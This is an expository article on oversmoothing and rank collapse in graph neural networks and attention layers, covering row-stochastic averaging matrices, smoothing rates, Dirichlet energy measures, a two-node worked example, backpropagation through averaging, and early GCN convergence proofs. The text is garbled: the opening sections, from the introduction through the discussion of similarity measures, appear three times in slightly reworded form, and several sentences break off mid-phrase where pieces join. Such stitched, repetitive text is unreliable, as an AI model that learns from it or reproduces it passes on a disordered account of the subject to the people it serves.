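# Oversmoothing in Deep Attention and Message-Passing Networks: How Averaging Erases Differences and Weakens Gradients

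## Layers that average, and how error signals travel back through them

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as molecules, citation records or social ties. A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Both kinds of model represent each item (a graph node or a token) as a feature vector, which is a list of numbers, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an item's new vector by taking a weighted average of other items' vectors and then applying a transformation that is the same for every item.

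Averaging carries information from one item to another, so neither model could do without it. But averages differ from each other less than their inputs do, and a deep stack averages repeatedly until all items have nearly the same vector. Researchers on graph networks call this oversmoothing. Transformer researchers usually call it rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same non-zero vector has rank one. Most graph networks in practical use have only a few layers, while image-recognition networks have tens or hundreds. *A Survey on Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (Rusch, Bronstein and Mishra, 2023) lists oversmoothing among the reasons.

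To train a network, an algorithm measures the error at the output, works backwards through the layers to find how the error would change with each weight (the gradient), and adjusts the weights a little. On the way back, the error signals are multiplied by the transposes of the same averaging matrices that were applied to the features on the way forward. In a deep stack, items can then become alike, signals can shrink to zero, and training can stop. The literature has often conflated these three problems. Features that have all shrunk to zero are trivially alike, but features that are alike need not be small, and neither condition alone determines whether the weights still receive a usable gradient.

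### One equation for both kinds of layer

Stack the feature vectors of n items as the rows of a matrix X. A plain graph layer, in the notation of Keriven (2025), in *Backward Oversmoothing*, is then

X(k) = ρ(P X(k−1) W(k)),

where the number in brackets counts layers. The n-by-n matrix P multiplies from the left, so it mixes items: row i of P holds the weights with which item i collects from all the others. The weight matrix W(k) multiplies from the right and mixes the features within each item, in the same way for every item; training adjusts its entries. The activation function ρ acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The matrix inside the brackets, H(k) = P X(k−1) W(k), holds the pre-activation features, and the backward pass will need it.

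This split between P and the rest is general enough to classify many graph architectures. In *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026) sort more than 200 of them by separating where information moves, which P determines, from what moves.

The simplest P for a graph is the mean over neighbours, P = D⁻¹A. A is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, and D is the diagonal matrix of degrees, where a node's degree is its number of neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN), probably the most studied graph model, uses a symmetric variant, (D+I)^(−1/2) (A+I) (D+I)^(−1/2), which gives every node an edge to itself and scales each weight by the degrees at both ends. The rows of the GCN matrix do not in general sum to 1, which complicates some of the analysis below.

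An attention layer computes its P. From the incoming features it forms queries Q = X W_Q, keys K = X W_K and values V = X W_V, with three learned weight matrices. The score of token j for token i is the inner product of i's query with j's key, divided by √d, where d is the width of those vectors. A softmax then turns each row of scores into weights by exponentiating every score and dividing by the row's total:

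P = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = P X W_V.

*A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* (Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attention head is the graph layer with W_V in place of W and no activation function. A full transformer block runs several such heads in parallel, followed by a small feed-forward network. It also adds skip connections and normalisation around both parts, and these change the outcome a good deal.

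GCNs and attention differ in where P comes from. In a GCN the graph fixes P, so fifty layers without activation functions apply the fiftieth power of one matrix. In attention P depends on the features that enter the layer, so it changes between layers and between input texts, and the analysis has to deal with a product P(L)···P(2)P(1) of different matrices. Textbooks cover powers of a single matrix, but products of matrices that depend on the data are considerably harder to analyze, which is one reason proofs for attention came later.

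*Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2023) describes graph attention networks (GATs) as applying a softmax over only each node's neighbours, so the graph determines which entries of P can be nonzero and the features determine how large they are. On this view, a transformer is a GAT on a complete graph, where every token is a neighbour of every other. Language models that generate text remove half of those edges with a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax and leaves P with zeros above the diagonal.

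### What repeated averaging does

Softmax weights, which are always positive, and the entries of D⁻¹A both form row-stochastic matrices, meaning that all entries are non-negative and each row sums to 1. For each feature, every averaged value therefore lies between the smallest and largest input values.

The rows of P sum to 1, which is equivalent to P**1** = **1**, where **1** is the vector of all ones. So **1** is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue 1, and averaging doesn't change the items' values once they agree. No eigenvalue of a row-stochastic matrix exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the other eigenvalues determine what happens to disagreements. If P has a full set of eigenvectors, any assignment of values to items is the sum of a constant part, which stays the same at every step, and other parts, each of which P multiplies by its own eigenvalue. The slowest of these to shrink has the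 eigenvalue with the second-largest absolute value, and that absolute value is the smoothing rate λ.

One example is a triangle with a fourth node attached to one of its corners, a graph that Bison and Sperduti (2025) use for a different purpose in *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures*. The node degrees are 3, 2, 2 and 1. The eigenvalues of P = D⁻¹A are 1, about 0.23, −0.5 and about −0.73, so λ is about 0.73. After ten steps, the slowest-decaying difference has shrunk to about 4 per cent of its starting size.

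Under conditions that I will come to, the powers of P have a limit:

Pᵏ → **1**πᵀ as k grows.

Every row of the limit is the stationary distribution π, which satisfies πᵀP = πᵀ and whose entries sum to 1. All items therefore end up with the same vector, the π-weighted mean of their initial features.

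## Layers that average, and how error signals travel back through them

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as molecules, citation records or social ties. A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Both models represent each item (a graph node or a token) as a feature vector, which is a list of numbers, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an item's new vector by taking a weighted average of other items' vectors and then applying a transformation that is the same for every item.

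Averaging carries information from one item to another, so neither model could do without it. But averages differ from each other less than their inputs do, and a deep stack averages repeatedly until all items have nearly the same vector. Researchers on graph networks call this oversmoothing, while those working on transformers usually call it rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same non-zero vector has rank one. Most graph networks in practical use have only a few layers, while image-recognition networks often have tens or hundreds. *A Survey on Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (Rusch, Bronstein and Mishra, 2023) lists oversmoothing among the reasons.

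To train a network, an algorithm measures the error at the output, works backwards through the layers to find how the error would change with each weight (the gradient), and adjusts the weights a little. The backward pass multiplies the error signals by the transposes of the same averaging matrices that the forward pass applied to the features. Three things can then go wrong in a deep stack: items become alike, signals shrink to zero, and training stops. The literature has often conflated these problems. Features that have all shrunk to zero are necessarily alike, but features can be alike without being small, and neither condition alone determines whether the weights still receive a usable gradient.

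### One equation for both kinds of layer

Stack the feature vectors of n items as the rows of a matrix X. A plain graph layer, in the notation of Keriven (2025), in *Backward Oversmoothing*, is then

X(k) = ρ(P X(k−1) W(k)),

where the number in brackets counts layers. The n-by-n matrix P multiplies from the left, so it mixes items: row i of P holds the weights with which item i collects from all the others. The weight matrix W(k) multiplies from the right and mixes the features within each item, in the same way for every item; training adjusts its entries. The activation function ρ acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The product inside the brackets, H(k) = P X(k−1) W(k), holds the pre-activation features, and the backward pass will need it.

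*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses this split between P and the rest to classify more than 200 graph architectures, separating where information moves, which P determines, from what moves.

The simplest P for a graph is the plain mean over neighbours, P = D⁻¹A. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, and the diagonal matrix D holds each node's degree, which is its number of neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard model in this literature, uses a symmetric variant, (D+I)^(−1/2) (A+I) (D+I)^(−1/2), which gives every node an edge to itself and scales each weight by the degrees at both ends. The rows of the GCN matrix need not sum to 1, which complicates measuring oversmoothing.

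An attention layer computes its P. From the incoming features it forms queries Q = X W_Q, keys K = X W_K and values V = X W_V, with three learned weight matrices. The score of token j for token i is the inner product of i's query with j's key, divided by √d, where d is the width of those vectors. A softmax then turns each row of scores into weights by exponentiating every score and dividing by the row's total:

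P = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = P X W_V.

*A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* (Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) points out that this attention head is the same as the graph layer, but with W_V in place of W and no activation function. A full transformer block runs several such heads in parallel, follows them with a small feed-forward network, and adds skip connections and normalisation, which change the outcome a good deal.

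In a GCN, the graph fixes P, so fifty layers without activation functions apply the fiftieth power of one matrix. An attention layer instead computes P from the features that enter it, so P changes from layer to layer and from one input text to the next. The analysis must then deal with a product P(L)···P(2)P(1) of different matrices that depend on the data, which is considerably harder than studying powers of a single matrix, a standard textbook topic.

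*Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2023) describes graph attention networks (GATs) as applying a softmax over each node's neighbours only, so the graph determines which entries of P can be nonzero and the features determine their size. On this view, a transformer is a graph attention network on a complete graph, where every token is a neighbour of every other. Language models that generate text use a causal mask to remove about half of these connections. The mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the entries of P above the diagonal zero.

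### What repeated averaging does

The softmax weight matrix and D⁻¹A both have non-negative entries and rows that sum to 1, so they are row-stochastic. For each feature, every averaged output lies between the smallest and largest input values.

Each row of P sums to 1, so P1ₙ = 1ₙ, where 1ₙ is the vector of n ones. This vector is therefore an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue 1, and averaging does not change the items once they all have the same value. No eigenvalue of a row-stochastic matrix exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the other eigenvalues determine how differences between items change. If P has a full set of eigenvectors, any assignment of values to items splits into a constant part, which P leaves unchanged, and other parts, each of which P multiplies by its own eigenvalue. The part that shrinks most slowly has the eigenvalue with the second-largest absolute value, and that absolute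 value is the smoothing rate λ.

*Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures* (Bison and Sperduti, 2025) uses a four-node graph made of a triangle with a fourth node attached to one corner. The degrees are 3, 2, 2 and 1. The eigenvalues of P = D⁻¹A are 1, about 0.23, −0.5 and about −0.73, so λ is about 0.73. After ten steps, the slowest-decaying difference has shrunk to about 4 per cent of its starting size.

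If the graph is connected and the averaging does not cycle, the powers of P have a limit:

Pᵏ → 1ₙπᵀ as k grows.

Every row of the limit is the stationary distribution π, which satisfies πᵀP = πᵀ and whose entries sum to 1. All items therefore end up with the same vector, the π-weighted mean of their initial features, which keeps only one number per feature from the input. For D⁻¹A, the weights are proportional to degree. In the four-node graph they are 3/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8, so a feature that starts as 1 on the hanging node and 0 elsewhere ends as 0.125 everywhere. If it starts as 1 on the highest-degree node instead, it ends as 0.375 everywhere.

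A random walk gives a more concrete picture of the limit. Row i of Pᵏ lists the probabilities of where a walker will be after k random steps from node i. The n walkers start at different nodes, but their distributions later overlap, and eventually the starting point makes no difference. *Aggregation Dispersion* (Ed-dib and Aboussalah, 2026) measures how far apart the rows are by averaging the squared Hellinger distance, a standard distance between probability distributions, over all pairs of rows. The paper proves that, for a fixed P, this quantity never rises with k and reaches zero exactly when Pᵏ has rank one. From then on, Pᵏ X has identical rows for any X. The paper also notes that features can become alike sooner than the rows of Pᵏ do, because the starting features, the weights and the activation function also affect them.

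The limit depends on both conditions. If a graph falls into separate pieces, each piece converges to its own common vector. Cycling prevents convergence. For example, two nodes joined by a single edge, with no self-loops, swap values at every step forever, and the second eigenvalue is −1. Keriven states the limit for any strongly connected P, which is slightly too broad, but the paper's next assumption excludes the swapping case by requiring the distance from Pᵏ to 1ₙπᵀ to be at most a constant times λᵏ for some λ below 1. A connected graph with at least one self-loop or triangle avoids this cycling.

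Attention matrices in a freshly initialised transformer can average far more strongly than a sparse graph. In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) analysed a softmax attention matrix over T tokens, with random query and key weights and orthogonal input vectors. The first eigenvalue is 1, as for any softmax attention matrix. For large T, all the others are at most of order 1/√T, so making the text four times as long halves the bound. With thousands of tokens, applying such a matrix once nearly replaces every token with the mean of all tokens.

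A causal mask changes the limit because the first token can attend only to itself, which makes the first row of P (1, 0, ..., 0). The mask also makes P triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. If every later token gives some weight to the tokens before it, every diagonal entry except the first is below 1, and π puts all its weight on the first token. Applying the same P repeatedly then makes every token converge to the first token's vector.

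The weights W can stretch differences back out. The standard measure of how much they can do so is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen any vector, which equals the matrix's largest singular value. The letter s stands for the largest spectral norm among a network's weight matrices. If s is at most 1, no layer's weights can lengthen any vector.

When P is symmetric, its spectral norm equals its largest absolute eigenvalue. Wu and colleagues warn that the two can differ when P is asymmetric, as it usually is for D⁻¹A and for attention. If two items both copy the first, both rows of P are (1, 0). The eigenvalues are 1 and 0, but P turns the vector (1, 0) into (1, 1), which is √2 times as long. A row-stochastic matrix has spectral norm 1 only when its columns also sum to 1. Keriven gives symmetry as the condition, which is sufficient but not necessary. Any proof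 that multiplies norms layer by layer has to account for norms above 1.

### Measuring how alike the items are

Two measures dominate the literature. One is the distance from X to the nearest matrix with identical rows:

𝓔(X) = n^(−1/2) · min over c of ‖X − 1ₙcᵀ‖,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The best c is the mean of the rows, so this is the typical deviation of an item from the average item. The other is the Dirichlet energy, which compares neighbours only. In the form that Rusch and colleagues use it is

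(1/n) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖², with j running over the neighbours of i.

On a connected graph, the distance and the energy are both zero exactly when all items are identical. The energy is a squared quantity, so when the distance halves, the energy falls to a quarter. Rusch and colleagues use the square root of the energy, which is zero in the same case and also obeys the triangle inequality.

They also gave oversmoothing a precise definition. A network oversmooths if a similarity measure of its feature vectors falls exponentially with depth. The measure must be zero if and only if all items share one vector, and it must obey the triangle inequality. This rules out at least one popular measure, the Mean Average Distance, which relies on the angles between feature vectors. If each node has a single feature and all the features have the same sign, every angle is zero, so the measure is zero even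 when the values differ.

The GCN fits this definition badly. Its matrix is not row-stochastic, and the vector it preserves has the entry √(dᵢ+1) at a node of degree dᵢ, so repeated propagation makes features proportional to √(dᵢ+1) rather than equal. *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (2025) gives a general energy that covers both cases by dividing each node's features by that node's entry in the dominant eigenvector of P before comparing neighbours. For a row-stochastic P, the entries are all equal, so the division does not affect the comparison. For the GCN, the result is the degree-normalised Dirichlet energy.

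The two energies are not interchangeable, although papers have sometimes treated them that way. Bison and Sperduti show that the normalised energy violates the definition's first requirement on any connected graph with unequal degrees. If every node in their four-node graph has the value 1, the features are as smooth as possible, but the energy normalised by the square roots of the degrees is about 0.21 (counting each edge once). I think the opposite mistake is more serious.

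## Layers that average, and how error signals travel back through them

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as molecules, citation records or social ties. A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Both models represent each item (a graph node or a token) as a feature vector, which is a list of numbers, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an item's new vector by taking a weighted average of other items' vectors and then applying a transformation that is the same for every item.

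Averaging carries information between items, so neither model could do without it. But averages differ from each other less than their inputs do, and a deep stack takes averages of averages until all items have nearly the same vector. Graph network researchers call this oversmoothing, while transformer researchers usually call it rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same non-zero vector has rank one. Most graph networks in practical use have only a few layers, while image-recognition networks often have tens or hundreds. *A Survey on Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (Rusch, Bronstein and Mishra, 2023) lists oversmoothing among the reasons for this difference.

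To train a network, an algorithm measures the error at the output, works backwards through the layers to find how the error would change with each weight (the gradient), and adjusts the weights a little. On the way back, each layer multiplies the error signals by the transpose of the averaging matrix it applied to the features on the way forward. In a deep stack, items can become alike, signals can shrink to zero, and training can stop. The literature has often treated these three problems as one. Features that have all shrunk to zero are alike, but features can be alike without being small, and neither condition alone determines whether the weights still receive a usable gradient.

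### One equation for both kinds of layer

Stack the feature vectors of n items as the rows of a matrix X. A plain graph layer, in the notation of Keriven (2025), in *Backward Oversmoothing*, is then

X(k) = ρ(P X(k−1) W(k)),

where the number in brackets counts layers. The n-by-n matrix P multiplies from the left, so it mixes items: row i of P holds the weights with which item i collects from all the others. The weight matrix W(k) multiplies from the right and mixes the features within each item, in the same way for every item; training adjusts its entries. The activation function ρ acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The product inside the brackets, H(k) = P X(k−1) W(k), holds the pre-activation features, and the backward pass will need it.

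This split between P and the rest is general enough to classify many graph architectures. In *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026) sort more than 200 of them by separating where information moves, which P determines, from what moves.

The simplest P for a graph is the plain mean over neighbours, P = D⁻¹A. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, and the diagonal matrix D holds each node's degree, which is its number of neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard model, uses a symmetric variant, (D+I)^(−1/2) (A+I) (D+I)^(−1/2), which gives every node an edge to itself and scales each weight by the degrees at both ends. The rows of the GCN matrix do not in general sum to 1, which complicates measuring oversmoothing.

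An attention layer computes its P. From the incoming features it forms queries Q = X W_Q, keys K = X W_K and values V = X W_V, with three learned weight matrices. The score of token j for token i is the inner product of i's query with j's key, divided by √d, where d is the width of those vectors. A softmax then turns each row of scores into weights by exponentiating every score and dividing by the row's total:

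P = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = P X W_V.

Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* that this is the same as the graph layer, but with W_V in place of W and no activation function. A full transformer block runs several such heads in parallel, follows them with a small feed-forward network, and adds skip connections and normalisation, which change the outcome a good deal.

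In a GCN, the graph fixes P, so fifty layers without activation functions apply the fiftieth power of one matrix. In attention, P depends on the features that enter the layer, so it changes from layer to layer and from one input text to the next. Analyzing attention therefore means studying a product P(L)···P(2)P(1) of different matrices. Such data-dependent products are considerably harder to analyze than powers of a single matrix, which textbooks cover.

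*Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2023) describes graph attention networks (GATs) as applying a softmax over each node's neighbours only, so the graph determines which entries of P can be nonzero and the features determine how large they are. On this view, a transformer is a GAT on a complete graph, in which every token is a neighbour of every other. Language models that generate text remove about half of these connections with a causal mask. The mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which leaves P with zeros above the diagonal.

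### What repeated averaging does

A softmax weight matrix and D⁻¹A both have non-negative entries and rows that sum to 1, which makes them row-stochastic. When such a matrix averages a feature, each output value lies between the smallest and largest input values.

Each row of P sums to 1, so P1ₙ = 1ₙ, where 1ₙ is the vector of n ones. This makes 1ₙ an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue 1, which means that averaging changes nothing once all items have the same value. No eigenvalue of a row-stochastic matrix exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the remaining eigenvalues determine how differences between items change. If P has a full set of eigenvectors, any assignment of values to items is the sum of a constant part, which stays the same at every step, and other parts, each of which P multiplies by its own eigenvalue. The slowest of these other parts to die out has the eigenvalue with the second-largest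 absolute value, and that absolute value is the smoothing rate λ.

One example is a four-node graph from Bison and Sperduti (2025), *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures*, in which a triangle has a fourth node attached to one corner. The degrees are 3, 2, 2 and 1. The eigenvalues of P = D⁻¹A are 1, about 0.23, −0.5 and about −0.73, so λ is about 0.73. After ten steps, the slowest-decaying difference has shrunk to about 4 per cent of its starting size.

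If the graph is connected and the averaging does not cycle, the powers of P have a limit:

Pᵏ → 1ₙπᵀ as k grows.

Every row of the limit is the same vector π, the stationary distribution, which satisfies πᵀP = πᵀ and whose entries sum to 1. All items therefore end up with the same feature vector, the π-weighted mean of their initial features. For D⁻¹A, the weights are proportional to degree. In the four-node graph they are 3/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8, so a feature that starts as 1 on the hanging node and 0 elsewhere ends as 0.125 everywhere. If it starts on the highest-degree node instead, it ends as 0.375. The limit keeps only one number per feature from the input, and that number is the same at every node.

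Row i of Pᵏ gives the probabilities of where a random walker starting at item i will be after k steps. At k = 0 the n walkers are on n different items; later their distributions overlap, and eventually the starting point makes no difference. In *Aggregation Dispersion*, Ed-dib and Aboussalah (2026) measure how much the rows still differ, using the mean squared Hellinger distance (a standard distance between probability distributions) between all pairs of rows. They proved that, for a fixed P, this quantity never rises with k and reaches zero exactly when Pᵏ has rank one. From then on, Pᵏ X has identical rows for any X. They also note that features can become alike sooner than the rows of Pᵏ do, depending on the starting features, the weights and the activation function.

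The limit can fail if either condition is dropped. In a disconnected graph, each piece converges to its own common vector. Values can also cycle without converging, as when two nodes joined by a single edge, with no self-loops, swap values at every step. The second eigenvalue in that case is −1. Keriven states the limit for any strongly connected P, which is slightly too broad because it includes this case. The paper's next assumption excludes it by requiring the distance from Pᵏ to 1ₙπᵀ to be at most a constant times λᵏ for some λ below 1. In a connected graph, one self-loop or one triangle is enough to prevent the cycling.

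Attention matrices in a freshly initialised transformer can average far more strongly than a sparse graph. *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) analysed a softmax attention matrix over T tokens, with random query and key weights and orthogonal input vectors. Its largest eigenvalue is always 1, and for large T all the others are at most of order 1/√T, so making the text four times as long halves the bound. With thousands of tokens, applying such a matrix once nearly replaces every token with the mean of all tokens.

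A causal mask changes the limit. It makes P triangular, so the eigenvalues of P are its diagonal entries. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of P is (1, 0, ..., 0). If every later token gives some weight to earlier tokens, the other diagonal entries are less than 1. Applying the same P repeatedly then makes every token converge to the first token's vector, because π puts all its weight on the first token.

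The weights W can enlarge differences that averaging has shrunk. The standard measure of this effect is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen any vector, which equals the matrix's largest singular value. Here s is the largest spectral norm among a network's weight matrices. If s is at most 1, no layer's weights can lengthen any vector.

For a symmetric P, the spectral norm equals the largest absolute eigenvalue. Wu and colleagues warn that this does not hold in general for asymmetric matrices, which are the normal case for D⁻¹A and for attention. For example, if two items both copy the first, both rows of P are (1, 0). The eigenvalues are 1 and 0, yet P turns the vector (1, 0) into (1, 1), which is √2 times as long. A row-stochastic matrix has spectral norm exactly 1 only when its columns also sum to 1. (Keriven gives symmetry as the condition, which is sufficient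 but not necessary.) Any proof that multiplies norms layer by layer must therefore allow for norms above 1.

### Measuring how alike the items are

Two measures dominate the literature. One is the distance from X to the nearest matrix with identical rows:

𝓔(X) = n^(−1/2) · min over c of ‖X − 1ₙcᵀ‖,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The best c is the mean of the rows, so this is the typical deviation of an item from the average item. The other is the Dirichlet energy, which compares neighbours only. In the form that Rusch and colleagues use it is

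(1/n) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖², with j running over the neighbours of i.

On a connected graph, the distance and the energy are both zero exactly when all items are identical. The energy is a squared quantity, so when the distance halves, the energy falls to a quarter.

Rusch and colleagues also formally defined oversmoothing as an exponential fall in a similarity measure with depth. The measure must be zero if and only if all items share one vector, and it must obey the triangle inequality, as the square root of the energy does. At least one popular measure, the Mean Average Distance, fails the first condition because it relies on the angle between feature vectors. If nodes have a single feature with the same sign on all of them, the angles are all zero, however much the values differ.

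The GCN fits this definition badly. Its matrix preserves a vector whose entry at a node of degree dᵢ is √(dᵢ+1), so repeated propagation produces features that vary with degree instead of becoming equal. *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (2025) gives a general energy that covers both cases by dividing each node's features by that node's entry in the dominant eigenvector of P before comparing neighbours. When P is row-stochastic, these entries are all equal, so the division does not affect the comparison. For the GCN, the result is the degree-normalised Dirichlet energy.

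The two energies are not interchangeable, although papers have often treated them as if they were. Bison and Sperduti show that the normalised energy violates the definition's first requirement on any connected graph with unequal degrees. If every node of their four-node graph has the value 1, the features are perfectly smooth, but the energy normalised by the square roots of the degrees is about 0.21, counting each edge once. The reverse mismatch, using the ordinary energy for a GCN, is more misleading. A GCN pushes features towards the degree pattern, on which the ordinary energy is positive, so if that energy falls to zero, the features themselves must have shrunk. In its experiments, *Position* (2026) avoids both errors by reporting the normalised energy for GCN-type models and the ordinary energy for models that average with attention or plain means.

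The distance and the energy can fall towards zero either because the items converge on a large common vector or because all their features shrink towards zero, since a matrix of zeros also has identical rows. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring the size of the features as well.

### Two nodes, worked by hand

Suppose two nodes have one feature each, with values 1 and 0, and each layer replaces a node's value with three quarters of its own plus one quarter of the other's. The averaging matrix P then has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). Its eigenvalues are 1, with eigenvector (1, 1), and 0.5, with eigenvector (1, −1), so each layer preserves the mean of the two values and halves their difference.

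With weight 1 and no activation function, one layer turns (1, 0) into (0.75, 0.25), and the next gives (0.625, 0.375). The mean stays at 0.5, but the gap between the two values halves with each layer, so after k layers it is 2^(−k), or about 0.001 at k = 10. Here 𝓔 is half the gap and the Dirichlet energy is its square.

Now let every layer also multiply by a positive weight w. The mean becomes 0.5·wᵏ and the gap (w/2)ᵏ. A ReLU would change nothing, since all values stay positive. After ten layers:

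| Weight w | Mean | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.054 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 28.8 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 512 | 1 |
| 3 | 29,525 | 57.7 |

When w is below 1, both the mean and the gap shrink, which is zero collapse. When w is between 1 and 2, the gap shrinks but the mean grows, so the network oversmooths without losing signal size. When w is above 2, the gap grows too, and the network no longer oversmooths by either measure. The change happens at w = 2, where the weight exactly cancels the effect of averaging on the gap (sλ = 1, with s = w and λ = 0.5).

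The gap of 57.7 in the last row of the table can mislead, because it separates two numbers near 29,500 and is only 0.2 per cent of their size. The ratio of gap to mean is the same in every row, since a single weight scales both equally and only P can change their ratio. Large weights therefore keep the items apart in absolute terms but leave them just as similar relative to their size.

### The backward pass

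Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, runs through the layers from last to first. Let 𝓛 be the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The backward signal B(k) is the matrix of derivatives of 𝓛 with respect to the pre-activation features H(k), with one row per item. At the output of an L-layer network, it usually resembles the prediction error. For example, if the loss is half the mean squared error, then B(L) = (H(L) − Y)/n, where Y holds the correct answers.

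To get from layer k+1 back to layer k, start from H(k+1) = P X(k) W(k+1). Feature b of item j enters feature a of item i with the coefficient Pᵢⱼ W_ba. The chain rule multiplies each error Bᵢₐ by that coefficient and sums over all i and a, and the result, in matrix form, is Pᵀ B(k+1) W(k+1)ᵀ. That is the derivative with respect to X(k). Since X(k) = ρ(H(k)), one more factor takes it to H(k):

B(k) = ρ′(H(k)) ⊙ (Pᵀ B(k+1) W(k+1)ᵀ).

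Here ⊙ is entrywise multiplication and ρ′ is the derivative of the activation function. For ReLU, ρ′ is 1 where the feature was positive and 0 where it was negative. The recursion is exact when P is fixed. In attention, P depends on X(k), so the error also travels back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

Apart from ρ′, this is the forward layer with both matrices transposed. If item i drew a quarter of its input from item j, then a quarter of i's error goes back to j. The columns of Pᵀ sum to 1 but its rows generally do not, so it redistributes the error among items and preserves the total, rather than averaging. Without activation functions, (Pᵀ)ᵏ → π1ₙᵀ, so item i ends up with a share πᵢ of the total error. On the four-node graph, the most connected node ends up with three eighths of the error and the hanging node with one eighth, wherever the error arose. Features converge to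 the same value for every item, but errors do so only if the columns of P also sum to 1.

The gradient that training actually uses is the one for the weights. W(k) enters the loss through H(k) = P X(k−1) W(k), and the same bookkeeping gives

∂𝓛/∂W(k) = (P X(k−1))ᵀ B(k).

The gradient for the layer's weights is the matrix product of a forward factor, the averaged features that enter the layer, and a backward factor, the error that returns to it. The gradient can be small because either factor is small. It can also be small when both factors are large, because the matrix product sums over items, and positive and negative contributions from different items may cancel.

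In the first layers, the features have been through hardly any averaging, while the error signal has passed back through nearly the whole stack. Near the output, the reverse is true. If the inputs are of ordinary size, a vanishing gradient in layer 1 of a deep network must therefore come from the backward signal or from cancellation. Smooth features near the output do not by themselves explain it.

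## The first proofs for graph networks, 2018 to 2023

The GCN worked best when it was shallow. Kipf and Welling, who introduced it in 2017, used two layers, and later users found that accuracy stopped improving or fell beyond two or three. This was puzzling because deep networks had succeeded at image recognition. It was also a practical problem, because each node in a two-layer GCN receives information only from nodes at most two edges away. When few nodes have labels, much of the graph is farther than that from any labeled node.

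Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, traced the success of shallow GCNs and the failure of deep ones to the same operation. They compared GCNs with networks that had no averaging matrix but were otherwise the same. The test data were Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, where the task is to assign each paper to one of seven topics from the words it contains. With 20 labelled papers per topic, the accuracies were:

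| Layers | No averaging | GCN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53.1% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 55.9% | 79.8% |

One round of averaging raised classification accuracy by almost 18 percentage points. Papers tend to cite others on the same topic, so averaging over citations makes papers within a topic more alike and easier to classify.

Li and colleagues identified this operation with Laplacian smoothing, an older technique from computer graphics. It moves each point part of the way towards the mean of its neighbours:

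new xᵢ = (1 − γ) xᵢ + γ · (mean over i and its neighbours), with γ between 0 and 1.

Setting γ = 1 gives the averaging matrix (D+I)⁻¹(A+I), and normalising symmetrically instead of by rows turns it into the GCN matrix.

Too many rounds of smoothing also mix nodes from different groups. "Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning" illustrates this by plotting the two-dimensional outputs of GCNs with random weights on Zachary's karate club, a social network of 34 people in two groups. Two layers separated the groups fairly well, but with three, four and five layers the points mixed. The plots show that mixing can happen within a few layers on a small, well-connected graph, but not that it is what lowers the accuracy of trained networks. The paper also notes that deep GCNs are much harder to train, which could also lower accuracy.

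### The bound in three steps

The convergence proof in that paper covers repeated averaging without weights or activation functions. Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, proved a bound that includes both.

Take a connected graph and let P be the GCN matrix. Let e be the vector of length 1 whose entries are proportional to √(dᵢ+1). P leaves e unchanged, so the natural quantity to follow is the distance from the features to the matrices whose columns are all multiples of e:

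d(X) = min over c of ‖X − e cᵀ‖.

We can write the features as X = e cᵀ + R, where every column of R is perpendicular to e. Then d(X) = ‖R‖, and each part of a layer affects this norm in a simple way.

The averaging matrix P is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Each column of R is a combination of the eigenvectors other than e, and P multiplies each of these by an eigenvalue of absolute value at most λ. The squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add, so ‖PR‖ ≤ λ‖R‖.

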